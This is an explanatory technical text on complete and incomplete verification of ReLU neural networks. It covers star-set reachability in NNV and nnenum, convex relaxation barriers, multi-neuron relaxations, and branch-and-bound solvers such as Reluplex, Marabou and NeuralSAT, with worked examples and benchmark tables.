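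The convex hull of the L-shape, the smallest convex set containing it, is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the rest of the network is linear, the triangle's extra points don't change the minimum. Every point in a convex hull is a weighted average of points in the original set, so a linear function has the same minimum on the hull as on the set. For F = 1.5 − u₁ − u₂, the triangle gives the correct minimum of 0.5.

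They do matter if another layer of ReLUs follows. Suppose the next layer computes

min(u₁, u₂) = u₂ − ReLU(u₂ − u₁),

and the query is whether this stays below 0.4. On the L-shape one coordinate is always 0, so the minimum of the two is always 0 and the property holds comfortably. On the triangle, min(u₁, u₂) reaches 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5). The lower bound on F = 0.4 − min(u₁, u₂) is then −0.1, even if the verifier handles every later step exactly.

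A union of two convex sets represents the L-shape exactly, since the L-shape consists of two line segments. The same approach works for any feed-forward ReLU network. The inputs in X that produce a given pattern of active and inactive neurons form a (possibly empty) polytope. The network is affine on this polytope, so the corresponding outputs also form a polytope. There are finitely many patterns, so the exact output set is a finite union of polytopes. An abstraction with the precision that Geng and colleagues describe therefore exists for these networks, but it may need very many sets.

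### Star sets

A verifier that tracks such unions needs a representation that makes both affine maps and cuts fast to compute. Affine maps are slow to compute on polytopes stored as lists of inequalities, and an earlier exact method often had to convert between these lists and lists of corners. In 2019, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed star sets instead in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, and measured their exact algorithm as more than 70 times faster than the polytope method.

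A star consists of a centre c, a list of vectors v₁, …, vₘ and a system of linear inequalities Ce ≤ d on the coefficients e₁, …, eₘ. It describes the points

x = c + e₁v₁ + … + eₘvₘ, for all e with Ce ≤ d.

If the inequalities only require each coefficient to lie between −1 and 1, the star is a zonotope. With more general inequalities, a star can represent any polytope. The exact algorithm works as follows.

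1. For an affine step Wz + b, it replaces c with Wc + b and each vector vᵢ with Wvᵢ. The inequalities on e do not change.
2. It finds the lowest and highest input of each neuron, which linear programming can do. If the neuron is active throughout the star, its coordinate stays as it is. If it is inactive throughout, the algorithm sets that coordinate of c and of every vector to 0.
3. If the neuron is unstable, the algorithm makes two copies of the star. It adds the condition that the neuron's input is at least 0 to one copy, and the condition that it is at most 0 to the other. It then sets the neuron's coordinate to 0 in the second copy.
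4. After the last layer, it adds the condition for a violation, F ≤ 0, to each star. Linear programming then determines whether any coefficients satisfy all the inequalities. The property holds if there are none for any star.

Adding a condition in steps 3 and 4 is simple because the algorithm can rewrite a condition on x as one on e. If V is the matrix whose columns are the vectors, the cut hᵀx ≤ g becomes (hᵀV)e ≤ g − hᵀc, which adds one row to the system of inequalities (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023, *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions*). The two copies in step 3 overlap where the neuron's input is 0, but this causes no error because both give an output of 0 there.

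In the two-neuron network, the star for the segment has centre (0, 0), one vector (1, −1) and the condition −1 ≤ e ≤ 1. The first neuron is unstable, so the algorithm splits the star at e = 0. For e ≥ 0, the second neuron's input is −e, which is never positive, so the neuron is inactive and the result is (e, 0). For e ≤ 0, the second neuron is active and the result is (0, −e). The algorithm ends with two stars, although two neurons have four possible activation patterns. Since min(u₁, u₂) is 0 on both stars, the algorithm proves that this value stays below 0.4.

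The algorithm can also recover counterexamples, because the coefficients keep the same meaning in every layer. Suppose the property to verify is u₁ + u₂ < 0.8, which is false for this network. The violation condition leaves 0.8 ≤ e ≤ 1 on one star and −1 ≤ e ≤ −0.8 on the other. In this network e is the input x, so these two intervals contain every counterexample. For a general network, the algorithm combines the coefficients that satisfy the violation condition with the centre and vectors of the original input star. Tran and colleagues prove that this recovers the complete set of violating inputs.

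They also prove that the worst case requires solving 2ᴺ linear feasibility problems for a network of N neurons. Each problem has at most N inequalities beyond those for the input region and the property, and its number of variables never grows. For ACAS Xu, the family of 45 aircraft networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex, each problem has only five variables, one per input. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of stars, which usually stays well below the limit. On one ACAS Xu query, NNV, the tool that implements this algorithm, reported 338,600 output stars, one for each path through the network. With 300 neurons, the theoretical maximum is 2³⁰⁰, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

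The same method works for other activation functions made of straight pieces, such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0. Antal and colleagues split a star wherever the function changes pieces and apply the appropriate affine map to each part. In theory, their exact method needs no change when the input region is unbounded, but the relaxations do, because the usual upper line depends on finite l and u. *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (Antal, Ábrahám and Masara, 2025) extended the approach to all piecewise linear activations.

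### NNV's exact and over-approximate modes

NNV can also run with a single star throughout. In this over-approximate mode, it adds a new coefficient for each unstable neuron's output and constrains it with the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation, instead of splitting the neuron. For an ACAS Xu network, the final linear program has up to 305 variables and about 900 inequalities, but NNV has only one star to check. In the example with min(u₁, u₂), the single star includes (0.5, 0.5), so this mode cannot prove that the value stays below 0.4.

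The two modes also return different answers, as Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) explain in *NNV*. The exact mode returns "safe" or "unsafe" and can list the counterexamples. The over-approximate mode returns "safe" or "uncertain". If the answer is "uncertain", NNV simulates the network on sample inputs and changes the answer to "unsafe" if one violates the property. Only the over-approximate mode is available for networks with sigmoid or tanh activations.

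They compared several methods on two ACAS Xu properties, both concerning another aircraft directly ahead, using all 45 networks and four processor cores. The measurements date from 2020 and are now useful mainly for comparing the methods with one another. They tested NNV's own version of DeepPoly. ReluVal is a complete tool that uses intervals and splits the input region.

| Method | Property 3: proved / violated / unknown | Time (s) | Property 4: proved / violated / unknown | Time (s) |
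|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | 2 / 0 / 43 | 3 | 1 / 0 / 44 | 5 |
| DeepPoly | 10 / 0 / 35 | 72 | 0 / 0 / 45 | 7 |
| NNV, over-approximate star | 29 / 0 / 16 | 52 | 32 / 0 / 13 | 19 |
| NNV, exact star | 42 / 3 / 0 | 1,371 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 470 |
| ReluVal | 42 / 3 / 0 | 416 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 27 |
| Reluplex | 42 / 3 / 0 | 28,454 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 11,880 |

(The paper's text credits DeepPoly with 19 proofs of property 3, but only the 10 in its table of results add up to 45 with the 35 unknowns.)

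The exact results show how many of the "unknown" answers came from imprecision. For property 3, the over-approximate star left 16 networks undecided. Three of them violate the property, so no sound method could have proved it. The other 13 satisfy it, but the relaxation was too loose to show this. For property 4, three of the undecided networks violate the property and 10 satisfy it. The exact mode settled all of these cases but took about 25 times as long.

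However, a complete verifier can be faster without keeping every set exact. ReluVal uses intervals, which are far less precise than stars, but it gave the same answers about three times as fast on property 3 and 17 times as fast on property 4. Exact enumeration has to follow every pattern that occurs in the region, including those whose outputs are far from a violation. A coarse bound can rule out many of these patterns at once.

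Exact output sets can be reused when several queries share an input region. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020), which presents another exact method, notes that the sets computed for ACAS Xu property 1 can also be used to check property 2. This saves a lot of work because both properties take a long time to verify, which is partly why Tran and colleagues left them out of their main comparison.

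### Using coarse abstractions first

A verifier can treat some neurons exactly and over-approximate others. Bak (2020), in *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, finds that neither splitting the set at an unstable neuron nor relaxing the neuron to a triangle is always better. His tool nnenum combines the two, trying fast abstractions first and splitting ReLUs when these cannot prove the property (*nnenum*, 2021).

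In outline, such a verifier takes an exact star and tries to prove the property using a relaxation of the remaining neurons. If the proof succeeds, the verifier is done with that star, because the relaxation covers every output the star can lead to. If the proof fails, the verifier discards the relaxation, splits the exact star at an unstable neuron and tries again on both parts. A failed attempt takes time but adds no error to the sets the verifier keeps.

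Each split fixes the state of at least one more neuron, so no sequence of splits can be longer than the number of neurons. If the relaxations keep failing, the verifier eventually reaches stars on which every neuron is stable, and the final check is exact. nnenum can therefore use imprecise abstractions and still be complete. This procedure is a form of branch and bound.

The amount of splitting needed depends on the query. In the two-neuron network, the triangle relaxation proves without a split that u₁ + u₂ stays below 1.2, because its upper bound on the sum is 1. The exact algorithm would still produce two stars. For the query on min(u₁, u₂), the relaxation fails at first, but a single split makes every remaining neuron stable, and the proof then succeeds on both parts.

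Without further optimisation, this strategy can be slower than using no abstraction at all. The nnenum paper attributes this to over-approximation error that compounds across layers. Relaxing a neuron in an early layer loosens the bounds on later neurons, so more of them appear unstable. The verifier then relaxes these as well, which loosens the bounds further. If the proof fails, the time spent on the attempt is wasted, so nnenum relies on optimisations that make attempts fast and accurate enough to be worthwhile. With these, it outperformed every other tool on ACAS Xu in the 2020 competition, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

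NNV now works in a similar way. According to its developers' description in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), NNV first searches for counterexamples by simulation. If it finds none, it usually tries a loose relaxation, then a tighter one, and uses exact analysis only if both fail and the network allows it. The same report describes nnenum as using several levels of abstraction "without sacrificing completeness".

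## Why a tighter convex relaxation does not make a verifier complete

NNV and nnenum fall back on splitting or exact analysis when a relaxation fails. Geng and colleagues say only that a user can make the abstraction more precise. The simplest reading is that a verifier can keep tightening a single convex relaxation until it decides the query.

Tightening a relaxation settles some queries, as when α-CROWN finds a better slope. But if the relaxation covers only a fixed part of the network at a time, it fails on some networks, however tight it is. The tightest relaxation of the whole network at once would not fail, but computing it is no easier than answering the query.

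### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied how tight a bound a verifier can get by using the tightest convex relaxation of each neuron's activation function. Their framework covers methods that relax each activation function separately, including Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly. For ReLU networks, the best bound in the framework comes from a linear program over the triangles, with each neuron's l and u as tight as the triangles in earlier layers allow.

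Some verifiers compute their bounds by solving the dual problem. They penalize violations of each of the network's equations instead of searching for the lowest value of F. Any choice of penalties gives a sound lower bound, and the method looks for the choice that gives the highest one. Salman and colleagues prove that, for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other activation functions, the best dual bound equals the best bound from the relaxation, even when the dual problem uses the real activation functions instead of relaxed ones. They call this shared limit a convex relaxation barrier.

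α-CROWN can beat a linear program that uses looser values of l and u, but it cannot pass this limit, because here every l and u is already the best that triangles can give.

The theorem does not quantify how far the limit lies below the true minimum, so Salman and colleagues computed it. They solved linear programs for the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then one more for each rival class. This took about 100 million jobs on a 1,000-machine cluster and more than 22 years of processor time.

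The table gives some of their results for handwritten-digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or would misclassify after some disturbance of size at most ε. An attack gives a lower bound on this error by finding violations, and a verifier gives an upper bound by counting the images it cannot prove robust. The attack was PGD, which follows the network's gradient towards a misclassification. The exact solver used mixed-integer programming with a one-hour time limit, and the table gives a range where it ran out of time on some images.

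| Training | ε | Attack (lower bound) | Exact solver | Best single-neuron relaxation | Faster relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certifiable | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Certifiable | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

(Adversarial training uses disturbed images that an attack has found. Certifiable training minimises an upper bound on the error that comes from a relaxation.)

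For the normally trained network, the exact solver proved that the robust error is at most 13.48%, while the optimal relaxation could only prove a bound of 26.41%. So for at least 12.9% of the test images, the property holds but no method in the framework can prove it. The optimal relaxation clearly improved on the faster one but closed less than half of the gap to the exact solver.

Salman and colleagues also estimated the largest safe disturbance for ten images per dataset. On the digits, the relaxation's estimates for normally and adversarially trained networks were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the attack's. This is weaker evidence than the table, because an attack that misses a small violation overestimates the safe disturbance, which may explain some of the gap.

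### Relaxing several neurons together

Part of the error comes from ignoring how neurons in the same layer depend on each other. Mao and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1], so its output is always 0. At x = 0, the triangle relaxation, which treats each neuron separately, allows each one any output from 0 to 0.5, so the network's output range becomes −0.5 to 0.5. A relaxation that considers both neurons together can include the constraint that their outputs are equal, which makes both bounds exactly 0.

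*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, by Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, introduced the first relaxation of this kind, k-ReLU. It takes groups of up to k ReLUs from one layer and computes the convex hull of each group's joint inputs and outputs. The extra precision comes from the relationships between the inputs. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) describes how the method turns bounds on combinations of inputs, such as z₁ + z₂, into bounds on the outputs. The hull has 2k dimensions, and the computation needed to find it exactly limits both the size and the number of the groups.

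Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, made this cheaper by approximating the hulls. Their tool, PRIMA, works as follows.

1. It divides each layer into overlapping groups of k neurons, usually with k from 3 to 5.
2. It encloses the possible inputs of each group in a polytope with 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities. That is 26 inequalities for three neurons and 242 for five.
3. It cuts this polytope wherever one of the neurons' inputs is 0, so that every ReLU in the group is linear on each piece.
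4. It encloses the inputs and outputs of all the pieces in one convex set, and adds the inequalities for that set to a linear program.

Step 3 splits the problem into cases and represents the ReLUs exactly in each one. Step 4 then merges the cases into a single convex set, which loses some of that precision.

PRIMA proved robustness for up to 14% more images than earlier verifiers on ReLU networks, up to 30% more on sigmoid networks, and up to 34% more on tanh networks. It also verified a driving network with more than 100,000 neurons within a few minutes. Müller and colleagues still describe PRIMA as incomplete, and suggest using it inside complete verifiers.

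*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the single-neuron limit without grouping neurons. The triangle relates a neuron's output only to z, the weighted sum that enters it. The paper's relaxation relates the output to all the separate values in that sum, which gives tighter bounds than the triangle.

These results show that the limit in Salman and colleagues' framework does not apply to all convex relaxations. But no experiment can settle whether some larger group of neurons would be enough for completeness, because if a relaxation fails with groups of five, one can always try ten.

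### The best relaxation of a whole layer

Mao and colleagues answer this question with a proof that uses an idealised relaxation, P₁, which treats all the neurons in a layer together. At each layer, P₁ takes the set of values it has established for the inputs and computes the convex hull of all the corresponding input-output pairs. P₁ would take far too much computation for large networks, but no convex relaxation that works layer by layer is tighter. If P₁ is incomplete, then so are k-ReLU and PRIMA.

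Their example has two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

v₁ = −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5 and v₂ = −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5,

and ReLUs turn these into u₁ and u₂. The rest of the network computes

f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|,

using |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) for each absolute value.

The true minimum of f is 1. The sum v₁ + v₂ equals −2x₁ − 1, which never exceeds 1. If v₁ and v₂ are both positive, then u₁ + u₂ is at most 1, so f = 2 − u₁ − u₂ is at least 1. If either is negative or 0, the corresponding output is 0 and its term alone contributes 1 to f. The input (−1, 0) gives u₁ = u₂ = 0.5 and reaches the minimum.

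The input (−1, −1) gives (u₁, u₂) = (2, 0), and the input (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). A convex relaxation must contain both points, so it also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where f = 0. The best lower bound that P₁ can give is therefore 0. f exceeds 0.5 for every input, but no layerwise relaxation can prove it.

P₁ still improves on the triangles, which allow u₁ + u₂ to reach 2.8. P₁ lowers the bound to 2, the true maximum. But the proof requires excluding the point (1, 1), and no convex set can do that while keeping (2, 0) and (0, 2).

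Mao and colleagues prove that the constraints for later layers cannot rule out (1, 1), even though a linear program considers all the constraints together. The relaxation of the later layers must be sound for every point in the set it starts from, and that set includes (1, 1). No constraint connects the later layers directly to x, so the linear program does not encode the fact that (1, 1) is unreachable.

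In general, suppose a network applies f₁ and then f₂. The lower bound from P₁ is at most the minimum of f₂ over the convex hull of f₁'s outputs, so it is too low whenever f₂ is lower at some unreachable point of the hull than at any reachable one.

Their Theorem 3.3 uses this to show that the error can be as large as one likes. For any input polytope with more than one point and any number T, there is a ReLU network on which the lower bound from P₁ is at least T below the true minimum. The construction reduces the input to one number x in [−1, 1] and computes u₁ = x + 1 and u₂ = ReLU(x). As x increases, (u₁, u₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The straight line between the first and last points passes through (1, 0.5), which the network never produces. The remaining layers compute

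f = 2T|u₁ − 1| + 2T|u₂ − 0.5|,

which is 0 at (1, 0.5) but at least T everywhere on the real path. A single unstable neuron in the first hidden layer is enough to cause this.

Increasing T here only scales up the last weights, so the size of the error could seem to reflect only the scale of the output. Mao and colleagues therefore also prove that the computed range can be wider than the true range by any factor. Neither the size of the error nor this ratio matters much for completeness, because any permanent gap, however small, leaves some query undecided.

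### Relaxing several layers together

P₁ fails because, by the later layers, it has lost the information about how u₁ and u₂ depend on x. A relaxation that covers several layers at once can keep more of this information. Mao and colleagues write Pᵣ for the tightest convex relaxation that covers every r consecutive layers jointly. They count each affine map and each ReLU step as a layer, so the two-input example has five layers.

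If r equals the total number of layers, L, the bound is exact. The relaxation is then the convex hull of all the values the network can compute, from input to output. The output is one coordinate of each point in this set, so taking the hull does not change the minimum output.

Theorem 4.2 shows that a relaxation covering any fixed fraction of the layers, short of all of them, can have an arbitrarily large error: for every T, there is a network on which the error is at least T. The proof takes a network on which P₁ fails and inserts dummy layers in the middle that pass their input on unchanged. The network still computes the same function, but its original halves are now too far apart for the relaxation to cover layers from both at once. The relaxation can carry only a convex set of values through the dummy layers, and in the two-input example that set still contains (1, 1).

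For instance, suppose a relaxation covers 90% of the layers. Adding 55 dummy layers to the five-layer example gives a 60-layer network, and the relaxation covers 54 of its layers at a time. That is one too few to span the dummy layers, so the lower bound is still no better than 0.

Failing on one such network is enough to make a verifier incomplete, even if nobody would build that network in practice. The verifier could remove the dummy layers before it starts, but that rewrites the network rather than tightening the relaxation.

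Mao and colleagues' "universal convex barrier" means that for any fixed convex relaxation, there is a network on which it is not exact. Once the network is fixed, however, a relaxation that covers all L layers is exact, so Geng and colleagues are in a sense right that tightening can make a relaxation exact. But *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* notes that producing the tightest relaxation of an entire network is no easier than the original verification problem, so the goal of a tighter relaxation does not provide a method for solving that problem.

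Mao and colleagues have formalised all of the proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows logically. This guards against gaps like those that Sälzer and Lange found in the NP-completeness proof. Lean does not check that the formal statements mean the same as the English ones, so a reader still has to compare the two.

### The same function in a different network

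Precision depends on both the relaxation and how the network computes its function. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is the same function as the constant 0, but the triangle relaxation gives exact bounds only for the constant. This suggests changing the network instead of the relaxation.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove a result of this kind for intervals, the simplest relaxation, in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any δ above 0, some ReLU network approximates the function to within δ, and interval propagation through that network gives bounds within δ of the best possible ones on every box. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends this to a wider class of activation functions.

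The theorem guarantees that such a network exists, but a verifier has to check the network that someone has trained, and intervals may be very loose on that one. Even on the network from the theorem, bounds with an error of δ may not prove the property if the true minimum is positive but very small. Baader and colleagues cite earlier work showing that δ cannot always be 0, because some convex, piecewise linear functions of a single input have no ReLU network on which intervals are exact.

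The triangle does better with one input. Suppose a network computes a convex function as a linear part plus positive multiples of ReLUs, each applied directly to a shifted copy of x. On any input interval, the upper line of each unstable ReLU meets its graph at both ends, so the sum of the lines agrees with the function there. A convex function is highest at one of the ends, so the upper bound is exact. The lower bound is also exact, because the lowest output the triangle allows at each x is the true output.

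This argument does not hold for two inputs. In the network for max(x₁, x₂) on the unit square, the upper line meets the ReLU's graph at only two of the four corners, and the bound is too loose at one of the others, (1, 1). Choosing a different network cannot fix this, because Baader and colleagues proved an impossibility result for the maximum.

Mao and colleagues show that a slightly stronger relaxation is enough here. It still relaxes only one neuron, but it relates that neuron's output y to all the layer's inputs, including x₂, which enters the stable neuron next to it. Every combination of inputs and y that the network can produce satisfies y + x₂ ≤ 1, so every point in their convex hull does too, and the upper bound is exactly 1. The same argument works for every smaller box. k-ReLU gives no improvement here because it groups only unstable neurons, and the network has just one.

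Their Theorem 5.1 goes much further. For every ReLU network f and every input polytope X, there is another network that computes the same function on X and for which P₁ gives exact bounds. Let m and n be the true minimum and maximum of f on X. The new network computes y = f(x) as before and then adds a final step,

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n).

For y between m and n this equals y, so the function on X does not change. For any y, the first ReLU's output minus the second's is between 0 and n − m. These bounds are linear inequalities, so they still hold on the convex hull and keep the final output between m and n under P₁. In the two-input example, m is 1 and n is 2. P₁ still allows y to be as low as 0, but the added step raises the output's lower bound to exactly 1.

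But the construction uses m and n, the values the verifier is supposed to compute. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it impractical, and present the theorem as a result about which functions P₁ can bound exactly.

They also contrast it with the impossibility result for single-neuron relaxations, but the two results concern different tasks. Baader and colleagues ask for one network that is exact on every box, while Theorem 5.1 builds a new network for each region. If the region is fixed and m and n are known, even interval propagation can be exact on a network that clips y in two stages, first computing w = m + ReLU(y − m) and then n − ReLU(n − w). Interval propagation finds that w is at least m, so the second ReLU's output lies between 0 and n − m, and the final output lies between m and n. A network whose biases contain the answer is easy to bound with any relaxation. The max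 function is better evidence that joint relaxations can do more than single-neuron ones, since a single network works for every box without the answer being known beforehand.

### How often relaxations are enough

Theorems 3.3 and 4.2 are worst-case results, and their proofs build networks to make relaxations fail. They do not establish how often relaxations fail on the networks people want to verify. Salman and colleagues' measurements are more informative here, and they show that the failure rate depends heavily on training.

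For the network trained to be certifiable, at ε = 0.1, the best single-neuron relaxation proved 82.8% of the test images robust. The exact solver showed that 85.6% are robust, so the relaxation verified about 97% of the robust images. The faster relaxation was about one percentage point behind. For the normally trained network, the best relaxation verified at most 85% of the robust images, even though the disturbances were one-fifth as large.

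A practical verifier would also run an attack, which can settle the images that are not robust. Together, the best relaxation and the PGD attack leave about 4% of the images undecided for the certifiable network at ε = 0.1, 16% for the normal network at ε = 0.02, and 46% for the adversarial network at ε = 0.1.

Certifiable training raised the share of undisturbed test images that the network misclassified from 2.1% to 4.1%. With training for ε = 0.3, the relaxation came within 0.3 percentage points of the exact answer, but the network misclassified 39% of undisturbed images, so the close agreement is of little use.

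A tight relaxation may not be necessary for this kind of training. Salman and colleagues point to earlier work that used interval propagation, which is often very loose, to train networks with the best verified accuracy at the time. A crude method can be enough if training keeps the network easy to bound.

So someone who can choose how to train a network may not need a complete verifier for most queries. But this doesn't help with verifying an existing network, and some true properties remained unproved even for the certifiable network. Mao and colleagues conclude that a complete verifier should use convex relaxations only as a subroutine, inside a method such as branch and bound. In the two-input example, splitting on the signs of v₁ and v₂ separates the inputs that produce (2, 0) from those that produce (0, 2), so no single convex set has to contain both points.

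## How splitting into cases reaches a definite answer

The older tools that textbooks call complete also reach their answers by splitting into cases. They model the network exactly but rely on relaxations to make progress, and they are complete because of the search over cases in which they use those relaxations.

### One binary variable per neuron

A mixed-integer program has linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, give an encoding of the ReLU that they take from Tjeng and Tedrake. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u and output y, it adds one variable s and requires

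y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ us, y ≤ z − l(1 − s), with s equal to 0 or 1.

If s = 0, the constraints force y = 0 and z ≤ 0, so the neuron is inactive. If s = 1, they force y = z and z ≥ 0, so it is active. The encoding is exact for any valid l and u.

Mixed-integer solvers normally begin by dropping the whole-number requirement, which leaves a linear program. If s can be any number from 0 to 1, the two upper limits on y become limits on s:

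y/u ≤ s ≤ 1 − (y − z)/(−l).

A suitable s exists exactly when the left side is no larger than the right. Multiplying both sides by −lu, which is positive, and collecting the terms in y gives

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the upper line of the triangle relaxation, and the encoding already contains the two lower constraints, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. A mixed-integer solver therefore starts from the same triangles as an incomplete verifier. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) identifies the triangle as the lowest level of the Sherali-Adams hierarchy, a standard sequence of increasingly tight relaxations for mixed-integer programs. Higher levels would constrain groups of ReLUs jointly.

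In the earlier query, the verifier checks whether max(x₁, x₂) stays below 1.2 on the unit square, with F = 1.2 − x₂ − y and z = x₁ − x₂. The linear program reaches its minimum at x₁ = x₂ = 1 and y = s = ½, where F is −0.3, the same inconclusive bound that CROWN gives. The solver then tries s = 0 and s = 1. F is 1.2 − x₂ in the first case and 1.2 − x₁ in the second. Both are at least 0.2 on the unit square, so the property holds.

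Loose values of l and u make the triangles larger, so the solver may need more cases, but they do not change the final answer. α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, with l and u from α-CROWN, according to its developers in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues.

### Repairing assignments, and splitting when repairs fail

Reluplex searches for a counterexample by giving every variable in the network a value, then changing the values that violate constraints. Bunel and colleagues illustrate it with a network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −2 and 2. The hidden neurons are a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), the output is −a − b, and the property is that the output stays above −5. The property holds because a + b = |x₁ + x₂| is at most 4, so the output is at least −4.

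1. Every variable starts at 0. A counterexample needs an output of −5 or less, so the linear solver sets a = 1 and b = 4. All the linear constraints now hold, but the inputs of both ReLUs are still 0, so both outputs are wrong.
2. Reluplex repairs b by changing its input to 4. This breaks the linear equation between that input and x₁ and x₂.
3. The linear solver sets x₁ = x₂ = −2, which repairs the equation. The input of a is now −4, but its output is still 1.

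If the values ever satisfy every constraint, they form a counterexample. If the linear solver finds no solution even when each unstable ReLU is replaced by the looser conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u, no counterexample exists. In this example, the looser conditions allow a = b = 4 and an output of −8, so they don't rule out a counterexample.

Repairs can continue forever, so Reluplex splits any ReLU that it has repaired too often. In this example, one split is enough. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then a = 0 and b is at most 4. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then b = 0 and a is at most 4. The output cannot reach −5 in either case.

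Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, repairs the values differently. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that version 2.0 adds up the amounts by which the values violate the ReLU constraints and tries to minimise this total. If the total reaches 0, the values form a counterexample. If the minimisation gets stuck above 0, a different combination of active and inactive neurons might still give 0, so a proof requires splitting here too.

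Another early tool, Planet, chooses neuron states directly and uses triangles to rule out partial choices. On the example above, the triangles alone prove that the output is at least −4, so Planet doesn't need to split. (Bunel and colleagues give Planet's lower bound as −3, but this can't be right, because the network outputs −4 when both inputs are 2.)

This kind of search can run into the same contradiction many times. Suppose two neurons have inputs x − 0.5 and x + 0.5, so the first cannot be active while the second is inactive. If the verifier splits ten other neurons before reaching this pair, it may find the same contradiction in up to 1,024 branches.

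NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the 2026 competition, avoids this with a technique from SAT solvers, programs for problems such as 3-SAT. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, it records infeasible combinations of neuron states and skips every later part of the search that contains one. In the example, once the second neuron is inactive, NeuralSAT can mark the first as inactive without splitting. A recorded combination can be a small part of the choices that led to the contradiction, so one record can eliminate many cases. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) describes a similar method in an earlier verifier, Planet, which infers the states of further neurons from those already chosen and learns from conflicts during the search.

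### Branch and bound as the common form

Bunel and colleagues showed in 2017 that Reluplex and Planet are both forms of branch and bound, a general optimisation method from 1960. A branch-and-bound verifier needs a way to bound each case, a rule for splitting it, and an order in which to examine the cases. The table compares how five complete tools bound and split cases. Neurify is a later version of ReluVal.

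| Verifier | How it bounds a case | How it splits a case |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | Linear solver with y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u for each unstable ReLU | On a ReLU that it has repaired too often |
| Planet | Linear solver with triangles | On a ReLU, with no ranking |
| ReluVal | Linear bounds in terms of the network's inputs | On an input, chosen with gradients |
| Neurify | Linear solver on a relaxation | On a ReLU, chosen with gradients |
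| VeriNet | Linear bounds in terms of the inputs, then a linear solver | On the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the output bounds |

All five use a relaxation to bound each case. For the query F(x) > 0, a version that splits on ReLUs works as follows.

1. Put the whole region X on a list of open cases.
2. Take a case from the list and use a relaxation to compute a lower bound on F. If the bound is above 0, or the case contains no inputs, discard the case and go to step 6.
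3. Search the case for an input with F ≤ 0. If the search finds one, return "violated".
4. If a neuron is still unstable, split on the sign of its input z. Add one case with z ≥ 0 and another with z ≤ 0 to the list, then go to step 6.
5. If every neuron is stable, minimise F exactly with a linear program. Return "violated" if the minimum is 0 or less, and otherwise discard the case.
6. If the list is empty, return "holds". Otherwise, go back to step 2.

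Step 3 can save a lot of time, though it is not necessary for completeness. Henriksen and Lomuscio tested VeriNet on three digit classifiers and found 453 queries with violations. VeriNet, which searches for counterexamples by gradient descent, found each violation in less than a second and had to split in only one of these queries. Neurify timed out on several of them.

A two-input example from Mao and colleagues shows how bounds and splits work together. The verifier must prove that f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| exceeds 0.5 for every input, which is true, where u₁ and u₂ are the ReLUs of v₁ and v₂. All six neurons are initially unstable, and the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of 0, so the verifier splits on v₁. If v₁ ≤ 0, then u₁ = 0 and the first term alone contributes 1, so the relaxation proves the property without another split. If v₁ ≥ 0, the bound is 0.25, which is still below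 0.5, so the verifier splits on v₂. In one of the new cases, u₂ = 0 and the second term contributes 1. In the other, u₁ + u₂ is at most 1, every neuron is stable, and the exact minimum is 1. The search ends with three leaves, although six neurons have 64 possible combinations of states.

### Why the search always ends

Suppose k neurons are unstable over X. After the verifier splits on a neuron, that neuron is stable in both new cases and in every smaller case inside them. A sequence of splits therefore has at most k steps, so there are at most 2ᵏ leaves.

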